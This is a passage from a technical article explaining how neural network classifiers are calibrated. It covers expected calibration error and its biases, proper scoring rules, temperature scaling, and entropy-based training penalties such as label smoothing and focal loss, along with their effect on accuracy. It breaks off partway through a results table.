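# Consistency and entropy penalties for calibrated uncertainty in neural networks, and their cost in accuracy

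## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A neural network that classifies inputs usually assigns a probability to each class. The network is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 80% of the cases where it gives its answer a probability of 80%. A hospital that passes uncertain scans to a doctor relies on calibration, as does a car that switches to other sensors when the camera signal is weak. Many networks are not calibrated. Researchers have tried to fix this by adjusting the probabilities after training and by adding penalties to the training objective. The penalties discussed here act on how spread out the probabilities are or how stable they are when the input changes. How much these penalties reduce accuracy remains an open question.

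### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ real numbers, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, $\max_k p_k$, is its *confidence*, here 0.67. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

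Confidence is a single number from the distribution. *Predictive entropy* takes in all of it:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of $p$ is the average surprise at an outcome drawn from $p$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. In the example, it is 0.83 with natural logarithms, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

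Training needs a way to compare a prediction $p$ with another distribution $q$. *Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of someone who believes $p$ while the outcomes follow $q$:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Part of that surprise is unavoidable, because $q$ may itself be uncertain. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the avoidable part, the extra surprise from believing $p$ instead of $q$:

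$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

It is zero only when the two distributions agree, it changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places, and it becomes infinite if $p$ rules out something that $q$ allows. The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids both awkward properties by measuring how far each distribution lies from their midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

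$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common.

In ordinary training, $q$ is a *one-hot* label, with a 1 for the true class $y$ and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy then simplifies to $-\log p_y$, and its average over the data is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), the standard loss for classifiers.

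### Calibration and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1, a share $c$ of its predictions is right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This condition concerns the top class only. A stricter version asks every entry of the probability vector to match the frequency of its class.

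No finite test set can check the condition at every $c$, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) gets round this by grouping. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in the bin, out of $n$ in all:

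$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group contains half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.10$.

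A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients at a clinic are healthy, and a model answers "healthy" with confidence 0.7 for all of them. It is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it cannot distinguish healthy patients from sick ones. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues use this construction in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings* to warn that the model with the lowest ECE need not be accurate. The warning is particularly relevant to training penalties, because a penalty strong enough to make the model treat all inputs alike could also bring ECE to zero without making the model useful.

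### Proper scoring rules and what they add up

A *proper scoring rule* is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If $\ell(p,q)$ is the expected loss from predicting $p$ when outcomes follow $q$, the rule is proper when $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for all $p$ and $q$, and *strictly* proper when only $p = q$ reaches the minimum. NLL is strictly proper because its expected value is $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$, and the KL term is zero only when $p = q$. The *Brier score*, the squared distance $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$ between the prediction and the one-hot label, is also strictly proper. Under either rule, the clinic model has a higher expected loss than any model whose probabilities are calibrated and more informative.

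The expected value of a proper score splits into two parts. Let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction $f(X)$. Then, in the notation of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d_\ell(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_\ell(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

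For NLL, the divergence $d_\ell$ is $\mathrm{KL}(C \parallel f(X))$ and $e_\ell$ is the entropy of $C$. For the Brier score, $d_\ell$ is the squared distance and $e_\ell$ is $\sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcome frequencies. *Refinement* is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, regardless of the probabilities they assign, and better separation means lower refinement error.

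The twenty predictions above illustrate this split. Their score is the average squared gap between confidence and result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which comes to 0.245. Of this, 0.02 is calibration error, half of $0.2^2$, and the remaining 0.225 is refinement error. A model that gives all twenty a confidence of 0.65, their overall accuracy, has no calibration error and scores 0.2275. That score is lower, and therefore better, than the original's, even though the model provides less information about which predictions are right. Relabeling the original's 0.9 as 0.7 removes its calibration error and reduces its score to 0.225, which is better than the constant model's.

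Berta and colleagues prove the general result that calibration error is exactly the amount by which the best possible remapping of a model's outputs would lower its loss, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. They also tracked both errors as a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on the images of CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their minima at different points, so stopping at the lowest validation loss was a compromise that minimized neither. If a training penalty only lowers calibration error, remapping the outputs after training could do the same. Damage to refinement is more serious because remapping can't repair it.

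### Where ECE misleads

ECE is still the number most papers report, but averaging within a bin lets overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a simple example. A model assigns an event a probability of 1/4 half the time and 3/4 the other half, but the event is a fair coin toss unrelated to the prediction. Every prediction is off by 1/4, yet with a single bin the average prediction and average outcome are both 1/2, so the measured error is zero. More bins help, but *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that for any choice of bins, there are cases where the binned error severely understates the true error. Given unlimited data, a model's binned error never exceeds its true error.

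With limited data, ECE is usually biased in the other direction, upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.6. It will seldom get exactly six right, and because ECE counts every deviation as positive, the average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.12. For ten predictions at 0.9, it is 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.095 on the twenty-prediction example, so the 0.10 found there is not evidence of miscalibration. With a thousand predictions at 0.6, the average gap falls to roughly 0.012, which is still as large as some differences papers report between methods. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins with the least bias depends on the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions do better than bins of equal width.

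No perfect estimator exists to replace it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a hardness result for squared ECE. If a model's outputs cover an interval around some value $c$, then for any estimator and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are data distributions on which the average estimate is off by at least $c(1-c)/2 - \varepsilon$. At $c = 0.5$, $c(1-c)/2$ is 1/8, and more data does not reduce the bound. These distributions need a true error that varies sharply as confidence changes, which trained networks probably seldom produce. The paper's own measure needs no bins, because it sorts the predictions by probability and multiplies the errors of neighbours in the list. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a remapping of the predictions and measures how much it lowers a suitably chosen loss on fresh data. In expectation, this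 never overstates the calibration error.

A proper score is a safer guide than ECE for comparing methods. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) use validation NLL to tune every method they test, because a strong penalty can lower ECE while harming accuracy and NLL.

### Why networks become overconfident

One-hot labels set a target that no softmax can reach. For a training example of class $y$ the loss is

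$$-\log p_y = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr),$$

which stays above zero for any finite logits. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 in favour of the true class gives a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. A gap of 4 gives 0.982 and 0.018. The prediction was already right at the smaller gap, but training can go on lowering the loss by widening it. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, greater confidence is the main way left to reduce training NLL. On new data the network still makes mistakes, and it now makes them with high confidence.

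Guo and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, while LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85% but much lower accuracy. In one training run, the test NLL rose over a stretch in which test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was choosing classes more accurately while its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues found that greater depth, greater width and batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) were all associated with higher ECE, but did not claim to have shown causes. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so the further gains in calibration came with lower accuracy.

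That finding no longer describes networks in general. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), Minderer and co-authors argued in 2021 that the networks of that year were calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested newer image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them *under*confident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models rely on large-scale pretraining and heavy regularisation, so the direction of the error seems to depend more on the training recipe than on neural networks as such. For a model like ConvNeXt, a penalty that lowers confidence further would make calibration worse.

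Language models can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to write down a probability with each answer. The average stated probability was 88%, and the models were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models on the age questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The models wrote these probabilities as text, and they may differ from the softmax probabilities inside the network. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026)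 finds similar overconfidence in agents, although their stated confidence still helps to rank likely successes above likely failures. In the terms used above, much of the agents' error is in calibration, and their confidence retains some refinement.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair leaves the trained network alone. *Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

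$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With $T = 2$, the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. Practitioners choose $T$ by minimising NLL on labelled data that the network did not train on. This takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is the only parameter to fit. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

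Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Adjusting it also works on underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 this way. These figures have the faults of all binned estimates, but binning is unlikely to explain improvements this large.

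Temperature scaling, like an entropy penalty, can control the entropy of a classifier's predictions. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that entropy rises steadily with temperature, and that among all distributions with a chosen entropy, the tempered one is the closest to the original in KL divergence. Temperature scaling can therefore set a prediction's entropy at any level without retraining, while changing the prediction as little as possible. The paper also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that leaves every predicted class unchanged, apart from variants that give identical probabilities.

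Temperature scaling is limited because it applies one temperature to every input, so lowering confidence on doubtful cases also lowers it on clear ones. Kumar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a calibration term in the loss, and it made 72% of its predictions at an average confidence of 99.7%. With temperature scaling, only 40% of predictions were in that high range. This difference matters when people can skip checking confident predictions.

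Temperature scaling has a more serious limit under *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Accuracy on unperturbed test data from the training distribution is called *clean accuracy*, and a temperature fitted on such data may not suit other data. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of realistic image corruption at five levels of severity. For EVA, a recent transformer model, ECE was higher with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, but corruption then lowered its accuracy.

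A penalty added during training should therefore be compared with an ordinary network that uses temperature scaling, but many papers that report a drop in ECE compare against a network without it. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Wang and co-authors that changing the training loss improved calibration before such a correction but not after it. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on corrections made after training, recommends judging by the change in a proper score, which also reflects any harm to the predictions themselves. To be worth adding, a penalty would have to improve refinement or accuracy, treat inputs more selectively than a single temperature can, or work better under distribution shift.

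An *entropy penalty* trains the network toward a target spread of predicted probabilities, usually a wider one. It either adds a term to the loss, as the confidence penalty does, or softens the training labels, as label smoothing does. A *consistency penalty* adds a loss term that grows when the network's predictions for an input differ from those for a perturbed or neighbouring input.

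## How entropy penalties and softened labels work

Training on one-hot labels pushes the gaps between logits ever wider. The confidence penalty and label smoothing penalize these wide gaps, while focal loss slows the widening by giving less weight to examples that the network already fits. The three methods differ most in how they treat clear-cut examples.

### The confidence penalty

The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the usual loss. For an example of class $y$,

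$$L_{\text{CP}} = -\log p_y - \beta H(p),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, took the idea from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus stops an agent from settling on one course of action too early. They applied it to large networks trained on labelled data.

The effect on each logit has a simple form:

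$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\bigl(-\log p_k - H(p)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the surprise of class $k$ minus the average surprise. It is negative for the most likely class, so raising the entropy means lowering that class's logit. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example, the three rates are −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14.

If the first class is correct, NLL pushes its logit up at a rate of $1 - p_y$, or 0.33. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty pulls it down at only 0.028, so the network keeps getting more confident. Both rates shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1, but the upward push shrinks faster, so the two balance at a finite logit gap.

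The penalty is also a distance from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class $1/K$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel u) = \log K - H(p)$,

$$L_{\text{CP}} = -\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel u) - \beta \log K.$$

The last term is constant and has no effect on training.

Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version with an entropy target $\Gamma$, which replaces the entropy term with $\beta \max(0, \Gamma - H(p))$. This penalty is zero unless a prediction's entropy falls below $\Gamma$. Because entropy starts high and falls during training, the penalty is weak early on, when fast learning is useful, and stronger near the end, when overfitting sets in. It sped up convergence in early trials, but it added a second number to tune, and the simpler version performed about as well in most of their experiments.

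### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which Szegedy and co-authors introduced in 2015, changes the label rather than the loss function. Each entry $y_k$ of the one-hot label becomes $(1-\varepsilon)y_k + \varepsilon/K$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. A softmax can match this target with a finite logit gap, $\log(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5.

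Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, expand the cross-entropy with the smoothed label into

$$L_{\text{LS}} = (1-\varepsilon)(-\log p_y) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(u \parallel p) + \varepsilon \log K.$$

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both add a KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution to the loss, but with the arguments in opposite order.

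Suppose we replace each training label, with probability $\varepsilon$, with a class drawn uniformly at random from all $K$. The average loss over these replacements is exactly $L_{\text{LS}}$, so a network trained with label smoothing learns the probabilities that would be correct if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels were random.

### What the order of the arguments changes

Label smoothing penalizes extreme predictions much more heavily than an entropy penalty does. The label smoothing term, $\mathrm{KL}(u \parallel p)$, grows without limit as any class's predicted probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty term, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel u)$, never exceeds $\log K$. For a two-class prediction of 0.99995, the first is 4.26 and the second is 0.69.

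Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, place both penalties in one family. With $G(p) = -H(p)$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the family is

$$J_\alpha(u \parallel p) = \frac{(1-\alpha)G(u) + \alpha G(p) - G\bigl((1-\alpha)u + \alpha p\bigr)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this penalty becomes the confidence penalty, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes label smoothing. At $\alpha = 1/2$, it is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Meister and colleagues prove that the penalty is finite for every prediction when $\alpha < 1$, and that only label smoothing assigns an infinite penalty to a zero probability.

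Meister and colleagues care about this because of text generation. At most points in a sentence, nearly all the words in the vocabulary are wrong, and a model should be free to rule them out. Label smoothing instead reserves a probability of $\varepsilon/K$ for each of them. They recommend the other members of the family for this reason, although every member produced translations of similar quality when its strength was well tuned.

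### Focal loss

Lin and co-authors proposed focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

$$L_{\text{F}} = -(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an example at $p_y = 0.3$ keeps 49% of its loss and one at $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 1%. With $\gamma = 0$ the formula is ordinary NLL.

No entropy appears in the formula, but Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found a link. For one-hot labels the argument is short. Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p_y)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p_y$ when $\gamma \ge 1$. Multiplying both sides by $-\log p_y$, which is never negative, gives

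$$L_{\text{F}} \;\ge\; -\log p_y + \gamma\, p_y \log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y - \gamma H(p).$$

The second step holds because $H(p)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $-p_y \log p_y$. Focal loss is therefore an upper bound on a loss with an entropy bonus of strength $\gamma$.

The bound is loose, and the two losses are not interchangeable. With two classes, $\gamma = 2$ and $p_y = 0.9$, focal loss is 0.001 and the loss with the entropy bonus is −0.54. For an example whose label is certain, the loss with the bonus is lowest at $p_y = 0.68$, while focal loss, like NLL, is lowest at $p_y = 1$.

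A firmer explanation comes from the gradients. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient of focal loss for the last layer's weights is the NLL gradient times

$$g(p_y, \gamma) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \log p_y.$$

For $\gamma = 2$, this factor is 1.15 at $p_y = 0.2$ and 0.03 at $p_y = 0.9$. The gradient is therefore slightly larger than NLL's for a badly classified example and close to zero for one that is confidently right. The same researchers found that when a ResNet-50's test NLL rose late in training on CIFAR-10, the whole rise came from images it misclassified. They also found that networks trained with focal loss ended up with smaller last-layer weights than networks trained with NLL. Larger weights produce larger logits, which make a network more confident on all inputs.

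When $\gamma$ is 7 or higher, the factor is already close to zero at $p_y = 0.5$, so training stalls while predictions are still ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore choose $\gamma$ for each example based on the probability the network currently assigns to the example's true class. They use $\gamma = 5$ when that probability is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise.

### The best prediction when the true probabilities are known

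Suppose a blurry image shows a 7 in 70% of cases and a 1 in the other 30%. Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ given the input. If the network has unlimited data and can choose any prediction $p$ for this input, NLL is lowest at $p = \eta$, and the other losses have different minima.

For label smoothing, the average of the smoothed labels is $(1-\varepsilon)\eta + \varepsilon/K$. Cross-entropy with a fixed target is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the best prediction is

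$$p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

For the confidence penalty, the expected loss is $-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k - \beta H(p)$. Setting its derivative with respect to each logit to zero gives

$$\eta_k = p_k\bigl[1 + \beta\bigl(\log p_k + H(p)\bigr)\bigr].$$

This gives the true probability in terms of the prediction, so finding $p$ takes a numerical search. With two classes it simplifies to $\eta = p + \beta p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

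*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) solves the same problem for focal loss. In its solution, $\eta_k$ is proportional to $p_k / g(p_k, \gamma)$, where $g$ is the same factor that scales the gradients. The table gives the best two-class predictions under all three.

| True probability | Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Confidence penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
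|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.683 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.879 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.983 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty give nearly the same result at a label probability of 0.7 but differ widely when the label is certain. In that case, the confidence penalty settles at a logit gap of $1/(\beta p_y)$, about 10 here, while label smoothing settles at 2.9. Focal loss distorts the uncertain cases most and does not distort the certain one.

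The settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are not equally strong. With two classes, the confidence penalty needs $\beta \approx 0.36$ to lower a probability of 1 to 0.95, as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does, and it then lowers a true probability of 0.7 to 0.65. Jin and colleagues paired $\beta = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.74$ to get comparable penalties on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also varies between papers. Mukhoti and colleagues share it among the wrong classes only, so their $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers a two-class label of 1 to 0.9.

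Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty is a proper scoring rule, because the best prediction under each differs from the true probabilities unless these are uniform. More data cannot remove this bias, because it comes from the loss. A network that reached the optimum for the blurry image would still output 0.68. The error is always toward the uniform distribution. In the confidence penalty's formula, $\log p_k + H(p)$ is never negative for the top class, so that class's predicted probability never exceeds its true probability.

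Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that focal loss is not strictly proper either, for any $\gamma > 0$. With two classes, the prediction that minimizes it is always underconfident, except when the true distribution is uniform or certain. It can also be overconfident when there are many classes and none is likely. The entropy bound does not show that this can happen, which is another reason not to rely on it too much.

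A biased loss can still improve calibration because real networks do not reach these optima. Overfitting makes them overconfident, while the bias toward uniform predictions lowers their confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the two errors can cancel at some value of $\gamma$. On CIFAR-10, the $\gamma$ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. If cancellation is the reason, the right $\gamma$ depends on how much a particular network overfits.

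The bias at the optimum is also reversible. For label smoothing, $\eta_k = (p_k - \varepsilon/K)/(1-\varepsilon)$ recovers the true probabilities exactly, and the other two losses have their own formulas. In the earlier decomposition, the bias adds only calibration error and leaves refinement unchanged. Temperature scaling cannot fully undo the bias, because different probabilities need different temperatures: turning 0.68 back into 0.7 takes a temperature of 0.89, while turning 0.941 back into 0.99 takes 0.60.

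### How accuracy can change anyway

None of the three losses changes the top class at the ideal optimum. Label smoothing shrinks every probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same. For the confidence penalty, the formula for $\eta_k$ rises with $p_k$ wherever it is not negative, so a more probable class gets a higher prediction. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that focal loss also preserves the order. A network at the optimum would therefore choose the most probable class for every input, which is the best any classifier can do. If one of these losses lowers accuracy, the cause must be finite data, a limited model or the optimisation.

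A small example shows how a limited model can lose accuracy. Suppose there are 100 inputs and two classes, positive and negative. Ninety inputs are easy, always positive, and have a score of 5. The other ten are hard, positive 60% of the time, and have a score of 0. The model's logit for "positive" is the score plus $b$, its only adjustable parameter, which is the same for every input. Minimizing ordinary NLL gives $b \approx 0.55$. The hard inputs then get a probability of 0.63, so the model classifies them all as positive and gets 96 of the 100 inputs right.

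With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the easy inputs have a target of 0.95. Their probability is already 0.993 at $b = 0$, so fitting them lowers $b$, and this effect dominates because they greatly outnumber the hard inputs. Training ends at $b \approx -0.91$, where the hard inputs have a probability of 0.29. The model now classifies the hard inputs as negative and is right on only 94 of them. A model that could lower the easy scores separately would lose no accuracy. Large networks are much more flexible, but they share weights across all inputs, so a milder version of this conflict could arise.

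When data is finite, a penalty that limits overfitting may improve accuracy on new inputs, but one that is too strong may stop the network from learning distinctions it could have learned. Training with a focal loss also stalls at very high $\gamma$, before the network learns to classify ambiguous examples. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) argue that the constant pull toward equal logits in all three losses may keep training from finding the best compromise between accuracy and calibration.

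### Targets that vary by example

Ordinary label smoothing gives a sharp photograph and a badly blurred one the same softened label. It also assigns every wrong answer the same probability, even though some are more plausible than others. In an example from Pereyra and colleagues, a network shown a picture of a BMW has clearly learned more if it rates "Audi" far more likely than "carrot" than if it does the reverse. For text, they tried smoothing toward how often each word occurs, which partly addresses this. Other methods keep the uniform distribution but vary how far, if at all, each example's label moves toward it.

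**Margin-based smoothing** takes its signal from the logits. Liu and colleagues define the distance of class $k$ as $d_k = \max_j z_j - z_k$, how far its logit lies below the largest one. They show that the label-smoothing term is close to a penalty on the average distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u \parallel p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d_k \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(u \parallel p) + \log K$$

A penalty on the average distance pulls equally hard whether the distances are large or small, and it would be satisfied only when all logits were equal and the prediction said nothing. Their alternative penalises only the part of a distance that exceeds a margin $m$:

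$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\, d_k - m)$$

They fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and tuned only $m$. With two classes and $m = 6$, the penalty is zero for predictions up to 0.9975. In that range the best prediction equals the true probability, so the loss has none of the bias in the table. When the label is certain, the best prediction is 0.9975 rather than 1. Because the penalty acts only on the most confident predictions, it does not correct an overconfident prediction of 0.9 on an input with a true probability of 0.7.

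Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, repeat the criticism that this penalty does not act directly on the true class. The true class usually has the largest logit, so its own distance is zero. This is less serious than it sounds because the largest logit also appears in every other distance, so the penalty still lowers it whenever another class's distance exceeds the margin.

**Variance-weighted smoothing** looks for examples on which the network is unstable. Seo, Seo and Han (2018), in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, run each training example through the network several times. On each run they switch off a random set of units (dropout) or skip random layers (stochastic depth). The variance of the resulting predictions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes a weight $\alpha_i$ for example $i$, and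 the loss is

$$L_i = (1-\alpha_i)(-\log p_y) + \alpha_i\, H(u,p).$$

Here $H(u,p)$ is the cross-entropy with a uniform label, so this is label smoothing with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each example. An example with a variance of 0.02 keeps a nearly one-hot label, while one with a variance of 0.5 gets a label halfway to uniform.

Seo and colleagues chose variance as the signal because, on CIFAR-100, both accuracy and confidence fell as it rose. The method needs no strength setting. Training is slower because every example needs several passes, but a trained network needs only one pass per prediction. The variance comes from the network itself, so it can be high simply because the network has not learned an example yet. Flattening the example's label then could slow the learning.

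**Dynamic regularisation** is more drastic. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selective Learning* that training with the same penalty on every example pushes confidence both up and down on each one, leaving networks underconfident on easy examples and overconfident on ones they cannot classify. Their method ranks the examples in each training batch by their current loss. For a chosen fraction with the highest losses, say 20%, it ignores the labels for that step and applies only a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. The rest get only cross-entropy.

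The ranking is redone in every batch, so an example can move between the groups. With a penalty weight of 1, an example that lands in the high-loss group 30% of the time is treated roughly as if its label were smoothed by 0.3. An example that the network always fits easily gets no smoothing. To create data with a known share of labels that can't be predicted from the images, Han and colleagues took CIFAR-10 and gave every image from two of its ten classes a random label from the other eight. This affected about a fifth of the labels.

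Han and colleagues also prove that their method has a lower calibration error than label smoothing, but only under narrow conditions. The proof covers a linear model for two classes in which the outliers follow the opposite pattern to the rest of the data. It assumes that training starts close to the correct coefficients, so a high loss already identifies the outliers. Real training starts much further from a good solution, and a high loss can come from a rare class or an unusual photograph with a correct label as well as from a wrong label. Ignoring those correct labels could reduce accuracy. The chosen fraction matters for the same reason, since the method always flattens that share of each batch, even if every label in it is learnable.

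The variance and loss signals both cause more flattening on examples that are difficult for the network. Bahavan and colleagues also allow the opposite. They sum the absolute values of the activations in a hidden layer and compare the total with a running average over training. They prefer this signal to the softmax probability, which clusters near 1 and hides differences between examples. A gate controls whether larger activations bring more smoothing, in the mode meant for overconfidence, or less, in the mode meant for underconfidence. The smoothing for each example stays between zero and twice the base setting, so a base of 0.1 can rise to almost 0.2 or fall almost to zero.

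## What entropy penalties cost in accuracy and in ranking errors

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss would leave an ideal network's predicted classes unchanged, so experiments are needed to find out whether they lower accuracy in real networks. A penalty can also worsen the ranking of a network's predictions by confidence, even while ECE and accuracy improve. People often rely on this ranking, for example when they send the least confident predictions to a human reviewer.

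### Results before and after temperature scaling

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang compared ordinary cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and a direct penalty on the size of the logits. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and an 8-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups (online posts sorted by topic). They trained each combination of loss and dataset five times and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, for three of the four losses.

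| Data | Loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 95.00 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| | Label smoothing | 95.21 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| | Focal loss | 94.77 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.46 | 6.43 | 0.95 |
| | Label smoothing | 90.09 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| | Focal loss | 87.84 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.64 | 19.53 | 1.35 |
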